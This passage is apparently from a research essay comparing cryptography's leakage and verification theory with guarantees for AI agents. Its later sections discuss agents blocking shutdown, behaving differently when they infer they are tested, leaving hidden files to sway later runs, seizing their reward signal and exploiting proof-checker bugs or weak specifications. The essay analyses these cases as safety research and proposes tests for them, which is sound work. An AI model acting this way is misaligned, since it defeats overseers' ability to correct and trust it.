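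An error can also be harmless until it reaches a threshold. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example in which an agent must pass through a costly state to reach a prize. Suppose the starting state is worth 0, the costly state −1 and the prize 20. Each attempt to leave the start succeeds one time in ten. The best policy cycles through the three states and averages about 1.6 per step. But people may rate the costly state highly because it leads to the prize. An agent that uses those ratings as its reward stays in the costly state forever and averages −1 per step.

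With these numbers, the agent can fail even if the ratings only partly confuse a state's true reward with its long-run value. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of the two. The agent behaves perfectly while the weight on long-run value is below about 17%, but above that it stays in the low-reward state. This counts as graceful degradation, because a small enough error does no harm, but developers watching the agent's behaviour would get no warning as the weight approached 17%.

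### Where the four agent theorems stand

AIXI is the hardest of the four to classify. If its model were nearly accurate for every action, the reasoning behind the simulation lemma would apply, with each possible history counting as a state, and its losses would be limited. But AIXI's learning guarantees cover only the actions it takes, and a fairly small change to its prior can keep it from ever trying some actions.

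Utility indifference is the clearest case of premise 5, that a broken assumption can destroy a guarantee altogether. The premise is too strong for quantilizers and off-switch games, at least for the errors in the table below. But in all four theorems, the quantity that multiplies the error can grow as agents become more capable or are given more to do. An agent that plans further ahead has a longer horizon, one that works for longer makes more choices, and one that is better at manipulation can change the probability of a button press by more. An error of the same size may therefore be harmless in an early system and dangerous in a later one.

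| Theorem | What is slightly wrong | Harm as the error goes to zero | What multiplies the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Its model of the environment | Goes to zero if the model is accurate for every action, but may not if it is accurate only for the actions AIXI takes | The square of the effective horizon |
| Quantilizers | The base distribution's probability of a catastrophe | Goes to zero in proportion to the error | 1/q for a single choice, and up to (1/q)^T for a sequence of T choices |
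| Utility indifference | The compensation for shutdown | Does not go to zero if the agent can influence the button without losing anything; otherwise there is none below a threshold | How much the agent can change the probability of a press |
| Off-switch games | The human's reliability | Goes to zero, but the robot stops deferring above a threshold, which is lower the more confident it is | The value at stake in each decision |

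## Putting the physical device into the theory: leakage models and an equivalent for agents

Researchers can calculate a bound on a small error only for quantities that the theory includes. The definitions that Kocher's and Manger's attacks got around did not include running time or error messages, so nobody could have calculated how much of either was tolerable. In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin (2003) warned that such attacks "threaten the very relevance" of the usual theory, and proposed adding the physical device to the theory.

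They describe a machine by its program together with a leakage function L(C, M, R), the mathematical stand-in for what an attacker learns at each step. C is the machine's internal state, M is the measurement the attacker chooses, and R is random noise. For example, L might give the number of 1s in a block of memory, plus noise. Micali and Reyzin restrict L with five axioms, which in paraphrase are:

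1. Computation, and only computation, leaks information. Data that sits unused in memory is safe.
2. The same computation leaks different information on different machines.
3. What leaks depends on the measurement.
4. Leakage is local. What a component leaks does not depend on what the rest of the machine did earlier or does later.
5. Anyone who knew the machine's internal state could calculate the leakage efficiently.

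Some familiar theorems fail in this setting. A pseudorandom generator is unpredictable if nobody who has seen its output so far can guess the next bit much better than chance. It is indistinguishable if nobody can tell its output from truly random bits. Each property implies the other for a generator that leaks nothing, but Micali and Reyzin showed that this equivalence fails once an attacker can observe the device. Suppose the generator's power use reveals each bit as the generator computes it. The next bit can still be unpredictable, because the leak reveals only bits that already exist. But an attacker who has recorded the power use can compare the recording with any string to tell whether the string came from the generator. A proof that relies on the equivalence is therefore no longer valid.

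### Four ways to limit leakage

A theory of leakage needs some limit on L. If an attacker can choose any efficient function of a device's entire internal state and learn even one bit of the result, there are programs that no method can protect. Cryptographers have tried several limits.

| Model | What the attacker can learn | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Only computation leaks | Information about data the device is currently using | Leaks from unused memory |
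| Bounded leakage | Any information about the key, up to a fixed total | Small leaks that continue for years |
| Continual leakage | Information without any overall limit, but only so much in each period | Larger leaks within one period |
| Probing | The exact values on a few wires | Slight leaks from every wire at once |

The first model rests on Micali and Reyzin's first axiom, which a real attack soon violated. Goldwasser's *Cryptography Without (Hardly Any) Secrets* describes how researchers recovered a large part of secret keys from memory chips after the computer had been switched off, when the keys were not taking part in any computation.

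Bounded leakage covers such attacks because it allows any information about the key to leak. In *Survey*, Alwen, Dodis and Wichs review schemes that stay secure as long as the total leakage is below some number of bits. If a scheme tolerates 128 leaked bits and the device leaks a thousandth of a bit per signature, the guarantee ends after 128,000 signatures.

*Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* (Kalai and Chen, 2011) classifies leakage by whether it is one-time or continual and whether it comes from computation or memory, which gives four combinations. The hardest is continual leakage from all of memory. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* (Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues) handles this case by updating the secret key over time. If the device above changes its key every 10,000 signatures, only about 10 bits of each key leak.

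### Splitting a bit in two

In the probing model, an attacker reads the exact values on up to q wires of a circuit. The usual defence, masking, splits each secret value into at least q + 1 random shares (Faust, Grosso and colleagues, *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults*).

To protect a secret bit a against one probe, the device picks a random bit a₁ and calculates a₂ = a ⊕ a₁. Each of these two shares is uniformly random on its own, like a message encrypted with a one-time pad. An attacker with one probe therefore learns nothing about a, but can recover it by using a second probe to read the other share.

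The device also has to calculate with a without putting it back together. Adding two bits with ⊕ is easy, because a₁ ⊕ b₁ and a₂ ⊕ b₂ are shares of a ⊕ b. Multiplying them is harder, because ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂, which mixes shares. The device picks a fresh random bit r and calculates:

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (r ⊕ a₁b₂)

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ (r ⊕ a₂b₁)

The two copies of r cancel, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = ab. Every wire carries a single share, a product of one share of a and one share of b, or a value that r makes random. A single probe still reveals nothing about a or b.

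Real attackers usually get noisy measurements of many wires, and masking helps against them too. Suppose an attacker can guess each of two shares correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The attacker then gets a right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which happens 52% of the time. With three shares, the figure is 50.4%. Each extra share divides the attacker's advantage by five, so the attack needs about 25 times as many measurements. Faust and colleagues note that the circuit's size grows only roughly with the square of the number of shares. But the protection requires enough noise, and each measurement must depend on only a few shares.

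### Glitches

Signals reach a logic gate's inputs at different times, and the gate responds to each change, so its output can switch several times before it settles. The extra switches are called glitches, and each one uses power. Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005) pointed out in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates* that earlier work on masked gates had assumed at most one switch per clock cycle.

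Suppose r arrives late at the gate for c₁, and its wire still carries a 0. For a moment the gate's output is a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂, which equals a₁b. This is always 0 when b is 0, but is 1 half the time when b is 1. The average number of switches therefore depends on b, and so does the power the chip uses.

In *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald tested whether this mattered in practice. They had a chip made with three versions of AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm. One version had no masking, and the other two used different masking schemes. Oswald and colleagues had proved that, in one of these schemes, every intermediate value is independent of the message. The researchers guessed part of the key, predicted the chip's power use under each guess, and looked for the guess whose predictions best matched their measurements.

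| Measurements needed to find part of the key | No masking | Masking by Oswald and colleagues | Masking by Akkar and Giraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on values stored in memory | 120,000 | Failed with 1,000,000 | Failed with 1,000,000 |
| Attack on logic gates | 25,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 |

Against the second attack, the scheme with the proof raised the number of measurements an attacker needed by only a fifth. When the researchers simulated its circuit, the number of switches depended on the secret data only if they included realistic signal delays, which cause glitches. The proof was correct for the algorithm, but the chip produced intermediate values that the algorithm did not contain.

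The successful attacks on masked gates used predictions from the chip's detailed design files, which attackers usually do not have. Attacks using simpler predictions failed even with a million measurements. The experiment therefore shows that the guarantee does not hold for real chips, but not that every masked product was easy to break. Mangard and Schramm nevertheless concluded in *Pinpointing the Side-Channel Leakage of Masked AES Hardware Implementations* that glitches were the biggest practical threat to masked hardware.

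Cryptographers responded by changing the model. In the robust probing model of Faust and colleagues, a probe on a gate also reveals every input that could affect its output during a glitch. A probe on c₁ then reveals b₁ and b₂, which together give b, so the circuit above fails. Engineers can repair it by storing r ⊕ a₁b₂ in a register, a memory cell that updates once per clock cycle, and calculating c₁ in the next cycle. The probe now reveals only a₁, b₁ and a value that r makes random. Faust and colleagues proved that designs of this kind are secure with any number of shares and that engineers can safely combine them. Tests on reprogrammable chips supported the result.

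Resistance to glitches and safe combination have to be proved together. *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* notes that several other hardware schemes had no proof for arbitrary numbers of shares, and Faust and colleagues report that such schemes had flaws as the number of shares grew. Even the amended model is a simplification. According to *Masking Security Proofs* (2019), the model closest to real devices is one in which the attacker gets a noisy version of every value, but most schemes have proofs only in the probing model because proofs are easier there.

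### Assumptions a laboratory can test

A typical theorem about leakage assumes that attackers learn at most, say, half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes, who prefer ad hoc countermeasures to formal models of leakage, doubt that anyone can be sure of this, since leakage depends on how the chip is built, how far away the attacker is and many details of the surrounding system. Leakage-resilient protocols also tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit.

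Their objection to formal models has support from within the field. In *Leakage Resilient Cryptography*, Standaert (2011) compared eight common assumptions with engineering practice and called a limit on the length of the leakage "completely unrealistic". An oscilloscope can take a billion samples per second, so even a microsecond of recording contains about 1,000 samples, while the key may have only 128 bits. Other models made attackers too strong by letting a chip's power use reveal bits of a key that the chip would not calculate until two steps later. Standaert also compared two ciphers with leakage proofs. The one with the better mathematical bound was easier to attack, because one of its components used each secret byte in 128 exploitable operations, compared with two for AES.

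In 2013 Standaert, Pereira and Yu, in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions*, proposed an assumption that a laboratory could test. Suppose someone who knows a message x and its ciphertext y, but not the key, can produce fake power recordings that nobody can tell from real ones. The real recordings then give an attacker no useful information about the key. Standaert and colleagues suggested making the fakes on an identical chip:

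1. Choose a random key k*, encrypt x with it, and keep the first half of the recording.
2. Decrypt y with k* to get another message x′. Encrypt x′ with k*, which gives y again, and keep the second half of the recording.
3. Join the two halves, so that the start matches x and the end matches y.

They then proved that a generator that uses each key for only two encryptions stays secure. After l steps, an attacker's advantage is at most 2l × (ε_prf + ε_sim), where ε_prf measures the weakness of the cipher and ε_sim measures how well an evaluator can detect the fakes. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 2,000 times the sum of the two errors. The guarantee degrades gracefully because the bound grows in proportion to these errors, and a laboratory can look for evidence that ε_sim is too large.

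Longo Galea, Martin and colleagues soon did so in *Simulatable Leakage* and could detect the fakes on several kinds of chip. Parts of a real recording are correlated with each other, but in a fake this correlation drops where the simulator joins the two halves. Their test can combine recordings made with different keys, so an evaluator with enough recordings will succeed. Deprez, Momin and Standaert confirmed the result on two more recent chips in *Simulatable Leakage, Revisited* and wrote that no significantly better assumption had appeared in more than a decade.

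The generator may still be secure even though the simulator failed. In a public contest cited by Standaert and colleagues, the best attack on one unprotected chip had almost no chance of finding the key from fewer than ten encryptions, so changing keys after two is still sensible. Deprez and colleagues suggest studying whether it matters that a fake can be detected if detecting it does not help anyone find the key. They also combine real recordings for ten of the eleven clock cycles with a theoretical simulator for the last one. But the theory shows only that this last simulator exists, not how to build it, so a laboratory cannot run the test.

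Koblitz and Menezes's question therefore has a partial answer. Laboratory tests can show that an assumption about leakage is false, but a chip that passes has only withstood the tests people thought of. The theory has still improved real designs. The work on glitches identified the gate where shares met, so engineers could put a register in front of it. In *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, Kalai and Reyzin (2019) claim only this kind of partial success, writing that the field has schemes that provably defend against some side-channel attacks.

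### A leakage function for an agent

No published theory appears to do for AI agents what Micali and Reyzin did for devices. The sketch below is an original proposal based on the comparison with cryptography, and only the results credited to named researchers come from the literature.

Let π* be an idealized agent, π a trained network, and h everything that has happened so far. The equivalent of a leakage function would describe how the network departs from the idealized agent after each h. It could have three parts:

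- The policy gap δ is the distance between the probabilities that π and π* give to the listed actions. It is 0 if they match and 1 if the two never choose the same action.
- The model error is the distance between what the network predicts an action will lead to and what the action really leads to.
- The unlisted effect ω is how much the network changes the world by any route other than its listed actions. To define it, imagine a simple script sending the same action in the network's place. ω is the distance between the probabilities of what happens next in the two cases.

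If the policy gap is known, the model error isn't needed, because a mistaken prediction matters only if it changes what the network does. The model error is useful when nobody can calculate the ideal action, as with AIXI.

Suppose δ and ω stay below fixed limits after every possible history, and the idealized agent causes some harm with probability at most α over T steps. Imagine running the agent and the network side by side, using the same random numbers wherever possible. At each step, their histories separate with probability at most δ + ω. The network therefore causes the harm with probability at most:

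α + T × (δ + ω)

With T = 1,000 and δ + ω = 10⁻⁹, the network adds at most one in a million to the risk. But this bound does not show that utility indifference works for trained networks. If a slightly wrong compensation makes a network block its shutdown button every time, when the idealized agent would leave the button alone, then δ is 1 and the bound no longer limits the risk.

A chip that leaks still encrypts correctly, whereas a network with a policy gap does something different from the idealized agent. The policy gap therefore resembles a fault, such as an attacker can cause by disturbing a chip during a calculation, more than it resembles a leak. Only ω is close to a side channel, and developers could test it in roughly the way that Standaert and colleagues tested simulated leakage:

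1. Run the network on a task in a sealed test environment, and record its listed actions.
2. Reset the environment, and have a script send the same actions at the same times.
3. Show an evaluator the files, running programs and network traffic from both runs, without saying which is which.

If the evaluator can tell the runs apart over many trials, the network has had an effect that is not on the list of actions. Some differences will be harmless, such as the memory needed to run the network, so developers would have to decide which ones matter. A clean result would have the same limits as a chip's. It also may not hold outside the test, because a language model can sometimes infer from its input that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a chip leaks in much the same way in a laboratory as in a shop.

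### Which axioms carry over

| Axiom for devices | Possible equivalent for agents | Whether it holds for trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Only computation leaks | An agent affects the world only while it is running | Mostly, but people can copy or alter stored weights, and saved notes can influence later runs |
| Different machines leak differently | Networks trained for the same goal depart from it differently | Yes, so each network needs its own tests |
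| Leakage depends on the measurement | Departures depend on the situation | Yes, and an attacker can often create the situation by writing a prompt |
| Leakage is local | A component's error depends only on its own input and state | Yes for a single layer, but this is not enough for a modular proof |
| Leakage is efficient to calculate | Departures are efficient to calculate from the weights and the history | Only in part, because the ideal action may be impossible to calculate |

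Locality is especially valuable because it lets cryptographers prove something about one component and reuse the result in a larger system. But it holds only approximately, even for chips, because nearby wires influence each other. Deprez and colleagues expect this to get worse as transistors shrink.

Each layer of a language model calculates its output from its input, so locality holds in a narrow sense. But a modular proof also needs a statement of what each layer is supposed to do. Training does not provide one, because it adjusts all the layers together to improve the final score. A later layer may come to rely on an earlier layer's errors, so correcting the earlier layer alone could make the whole network worse.

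Locality is more promising in the software around a network. Suppose two models separately review each change to a company's code, and a change goes ahead only if both approve it. If the models share no memory, each one's decision depends only on the text it receives. If each misses 1% of dangerous changes and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000. The two reviews then work rather like two shares of a secret, because one failure is not enough to cause harm.

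Shared training data can undermine this protection much as glitches undermined masking. If a flaw in the data makes both reviewers miss the same one in 200 dangerous changes, at least 50 times as many get through as expected. Engineers can fix a glitch by finding the gate where two shares meet and adding a register. Developers can train the reviewers on different data, but they have no comparable way to make sure the errors are independent.

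### What existing theories of agents cover

Nayebi's bound for corrigible agents is probably the closest existing result to a leakage-resilience theorem, because it limits how much each error can reduce safety. But like the simulation lemma, it does not cover unlisted effects.

Some theories of bounded agents replace the best possible action with the best program a given computer can run. This removes AIXI's need for unlimited computation, but training may not find the best program, so a policy gap remains. Theories of embedded agents come closer to covering ω, but it is hard to keep enough structure in them for a test. In Orseau and Ring's version, for example, the agent is only a collection of bits, so there is no separate list of actions for a script to replay.

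A theory of agents would also have to specify how purposeful an agent's departures from the idealized model can be. Standaert could reject models in which a chip's power use reveals future keys, because electrical current is not the result of planning. A trained network may be able to plan, so it could save a file now for use many steps later. Limits that are realistic for chips may therefore be too optimistic for agents.

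Developers can enforce some limits themselves. After each task, they can erase every place the network could have written to, so that a saved file cannot affect the next task, just as replacing a key limits what an attacker can learn from a slow leak. However, a file saved somewhere the developers don't know to erase could still affect later tasks.

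## Verified code and the missing specification for trained networks

Cryptographers' second repair, after leakage models, is to formally verify the code that carries out the algorithm in a security proof, because one arithmetic mistake in that code can expose a private key. Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do.

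### From a published standard to machine code

Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) presented *HACL∗*, a verified library of common cryptographic algorithms. They noted that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used library, had reported 11 flaws in its core algorithms in less than two years: six memory errors, three timing leaks and two arithmetic mistakes.

One of the algorithms in HACL∗ is Poly1305, which lets the recipient of a message detect tampering. It calculates with whole numbers modulo 2^130 − 5. The researchers got from that description to machine code in five steps:

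1. They wrote a specification in F∗, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. The arithmetic takes six lines. Addition, for example, is (a + b) mod (2^130 − 5).
2. They wrote a fast version in Low∗, a part of F∗ that resembles the language C. Processors handle 64 bits at a time, so this version splits each 130-bit number into three pieces of 42 or 44 bits. It adds the pieces separately and leaves the carrying for later.
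3. The F∗ checker, helped by an automatic solver called Z3, proved that the fast version always agrees with the specification.
4. A tool called KreMLin deleted the proofs and translated the rest into C.
5. A compiler turned the C into machine code.

Adding without carrying works in ordinary decimals too. For example, 47 plus 38 gives 7 tens and 15 ones, which is still 85. The method fails only if a piece needs more than 64 bits. A 44-bit piece leaves 20 bits unused, so a program can add about a million such numbers before it has to carry. The proof of addition assumes that no piece overflows, so anyone verifying code that uses addition must prove that none does.

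Zinzindohoué and colleagues proved that their code's output matches the specification on every input, that the code never reads or writes memory it should not touch, and that neither the instructions it runs nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secret data. F∗ enforces the last of these by giving secret numbers a type whose values code cannot branch on, divide or use as an address. The F∗ checker would therefore reject a program that multiplied only when a secret bit was 1, as the device Kocher attacked did.

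The timing guarantee itself rests on a leakage model in which the attacker sees only every branch the program takes and every memory address it accesses. The model leaves out power use and processors on which multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied.

The guarantee also depends on tools that the researchers list as trusted: the F∗ checker, Z3, KreMLin and the C compiler, unless the user chooses CompCert, which is itself verified. The specification must be trusted too. For the hash function SHA-256, the researchers condensed a 25-page standard into 70 lines, which people have to check against the original by reading both. They also ran the specification on the usual test messages, but noticed that these omit some lengths, such as 55 bytes, that would help reveal certain mistakes. They did not prove that any of the algorithms is secure, which takes a separate proof like the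 one for Alice's scheme.

### Where verified systems still failed

Verified code has a good record where its proofs apply. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but found some in its unverified front end, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) recounts. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

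A more recent test had a similar result. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, another language for both programs and proofs, and proved the new version correct. The same post describes how its writer removed the proofs and had another AI agent attack the program with about 106 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which had never been verified, and a memory error in the runtime software that every Lean program depends on.

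HACL∗ has been in use since 2017, and its code runs in Firefox and Linux. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that HACL∗'s developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany about 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

Bhargavan wrote during a dispute about libcrux, a newer and only partly verified library from Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and some resemble the failures in Bluetooth and WPA2. One was a missing check in an elliptic-curve key exchange, and another could make a nonce repeat. A third flaw caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's encryption.

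Kobeissi found the other four in specifications and proofs. They include a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof for the lattice-based standard ML-KEM. Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, disputes this. By April the firm had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects, according to its post *The Verification Facade* (2026).

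If a specification is wrong, a program that matches it is also wrong, and any proof that a correct program matches it must contain a mistake. Either way, the proof doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, and recommends that developers document exactly what they have proved and rerun the proofs whenever the code changes.

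### Why a trained network has no specification

When a specification of SHA-256 contains a mistake, someone can find it by checking the specification against the standard, which defined the correct output for every message before anyone wrote HACL∗. Developers of trained networks search for weights that score well, but they have no comparable standard, since nobody has written down which responses count as helpful or safe in every possible conversation.

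Developers do have some things precise enough to verify a network against, such as a reward model. But a proof that a network always scores highly would only be about the proxy reward, and in the best-of-n experiments the highest-scoring answers were often wrong.

An idealized agent is also a specification. "Maximizes U" determines what a network should do in every situation, once someone supplies U and the probabilities. Verifying a network against this specification would mean proving that the policy gap (δ in the previous chapter) is small after every possible history. Even with a complete proof, developers would still have to choose U.

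Specifications for single tasks are more realistic. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A sensible policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box, and forbids everything else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent may have read text written by an attacker. The paper also points out that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce such a policy on itself. Ordinary code outside the model could enforce it, and engineers could verify that code much as they verified HACL∗, but the policy still wouldn't ensure that the comment is true.

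### What researchers can prove about networks

Some narrow properties of networks are easy to specify. The most common is robustness. Given an image with a known label, the network must assign the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

There are far too many such images to test, so a verifier works with ranges. Suppose a tiny network calculates y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the specification requires y to be at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first term is 0 and y is at most 1, so the property holds in both cases. A network with n such units may need up to 2^n cases, so the best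 tools do a lot of computation to tighten the ranges before they split.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual contest between such tools. The networks in its benchmarks range from 100 weights to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the tools had six hours to settle 18 questions about it. The benchmark for vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, has two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Its proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, has roughly 40,000 times as many weights as either network.

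The contest has its own abstraction gap. Many of the tools model a network as using exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software used to run the network. The organizers fixed one version of that software and did not penalize output errors of up to 0.0001, but they acknowledge this is a compromise.

More computing power would extend these results to larger networks, but a robustness proof would still apply only to images very close to one that somebody has already labelled. It can't supply the right label for a new image.

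Other researchers study a network's inner workings to shorten proofs about it. Running a network on every input would prove how accurate it is. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, but one that reads ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^50. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked. Each part of a network that nobody understands adds a small error to the bound, and these errors accumulate.

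The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given up on strict proof and aims for reliable estimates of rare failures. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when 30 internal signals are all on, and each is on for half of all inputs. A million tests would almost certainly miss it. If the signals are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, without having to observe a failure. But if training has made ten of the signals into five pairs that always match, the true probability is 32 times higher. ARC therefore wants to detect this kind of structure and account for it in the estimate.

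Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them after training would be hopeless, so ARC plans to look for the structure during training. One of ARC's best results so far is a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with less computation than testing requires. That result holds on average over networks with random weights, and trained networks are harder.

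*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's opinion, also lists "something to align to" among the things the plan needs. This would be a mathematically defined function, possibly too slow to run, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The researcher calls it the most neglected part of the programme. One idea is for an AI system to leave hard questions to the user's future self, but the system could then score well by changing what the user will think. A precise specification would have to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that it has improved.

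### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose verifying ordinary programs instead of neural networks. They expect networks to discover useful algorithms and then help turn them into ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check the proofs and run only programs whose proofs are valid. Checking a proof takes little computation and does not require trusting whoever wrote it, because even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of control over physical equipment, so that a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety.

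A specification about safety in the physical world has to refer to things outside the computer. This is why *Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, includes a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that these plans will not produce strong guarantees against major threats in the near term, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers who verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars proved only that it was free of certain internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for around 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

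Dickson also doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

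A comment published with Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware can be switched off remotely. The comment is right that these guarantees do not need a model of the human body. A synthesizer can compare each order with a list of banned sequences. But an unlisted sequence may be just as deadly, and working out whether it is would bring back the problem Dickson describes.

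It is also unclear whether anyone would accept the restrictions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One reason given is that developers who gave up generally capable AI in favour of verified tools would be uncompetitive.

### When AI writes the proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided their plan into four steps: finding an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, and considered the last two steps the really hard ones. AI has since made rapid progress on both. An AI has produced a verified version of zlib. Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, said in his 2026 talk *Lean* that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.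 In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. Two people also made a verifier for networks in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second of thirteen in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what people still need to check after Lean has accepted a proof. A proof can be valid while the theorem is not the intended one. The post shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code included it, but a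 reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily assume that it did.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. A system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. This is good evidence in mathematics, because a garbled version of a deep theorem is usually false and so can't be proved.

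The same reasoning is much less reassuring about safety, where people often make the mistake of specifying too little. One of the main theorems about the verified zlib states that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. A weak specification is easier to prove than a strong one, so a successful proof is not evidence that the specification was the right one. If developers let AI systems write specifications as well as proofs, and reward them for finished proofs, training will favour specifications that require little.

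The proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 the developers of Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. A separate checker did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Such flaws matter more when a system trained to get proofs accepted writes them, because exploiting a flaw would earn the same reward as a real proof.

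For ordinary software, then, the specification and the tools that everyone has to trust are becoming the bottleneck. Trained networks have two further problems that better provers may not solve. First, a network may lack the property on some inputs that the specification covers, in which case no proof exists. When a proof about HACL∗ failed, the researchers could correct the code or add the missing steps. Developers can train a network on the input that broke the rule, but the change may leave other such inputs or create new ones. Second, a network may have the property without there being a proof short enough for anyone to find. This is likely when its good behaviour depends on billions of weights in no pattern that people or machines have identified.

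## How predictions about idealized agents compare with trained models

Nobody can yet prove that a trained network behaves like an idealized agent, but researchers can compare the two by experiment. The results bear on premise 7, the claim that theorems about idealized agents do not help predict what networks will do. If some predictions based on these theorems came true for the reasons given, premise 7 is false, even though the theorems guarantee nothing about the networks.

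### Scoring rules

Anyone who already knows that AI models cheat on programming tests can find an old passage that seems to foretell it. Four rules guard against this kind of hindsight:

1. Take the prediction as somebody published it, with its date and its conditions.
2. Score the outcome and the mechanism separately. A doctor in 1850 who blamed malaria on bad air from swamps could correctly predict more cases near swamps, but would have recommended the wrong protection.
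3. Ask what a rival explanation predicted.
4. Give little credit for predictions that could hardly fail. "Some models will sometimes resist shutdown" is almost certain to come true once people have tested enough models.

How much an observation supports a theory depends on how likely it was under the rival theory. Suppose the two theories start out equally likely, and the observation had a 90% chance under the first and a 60% chance under the rival. Seeing it raises the first theory's probability from 50% to only 60%. If the observation had a 10% chance under the rival, the first theory's probability rises to 90%. For trained networks, the main rival theory is that a network repeats whatever its training rewarded or its training text made likely, without planning towards any goal.

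These rules cannot correct for selective memory. People still discuss the five predictions below partly because something like them happened, so these five probably make the theory look better than a random sample of its predictions would.

### Going after the reward signal

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 article by Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard, collects the early versions of this prediction. Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 that several kinds of reward-maximizing agent would take control of their own inputs. Daniel Dewey argued, also in 2011, that agents like AIXI will generally find and modify whatever produces their rewards. For example, an agent that depends on people for its rewards would replace them with a more reliable mechanism. The prediction covers agents that maximize reward and learn a model of the world, but not, for example, agents whose utility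 function refers to that model instead of a reward signal.

A network that wants a high score and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a network believed about its grader:

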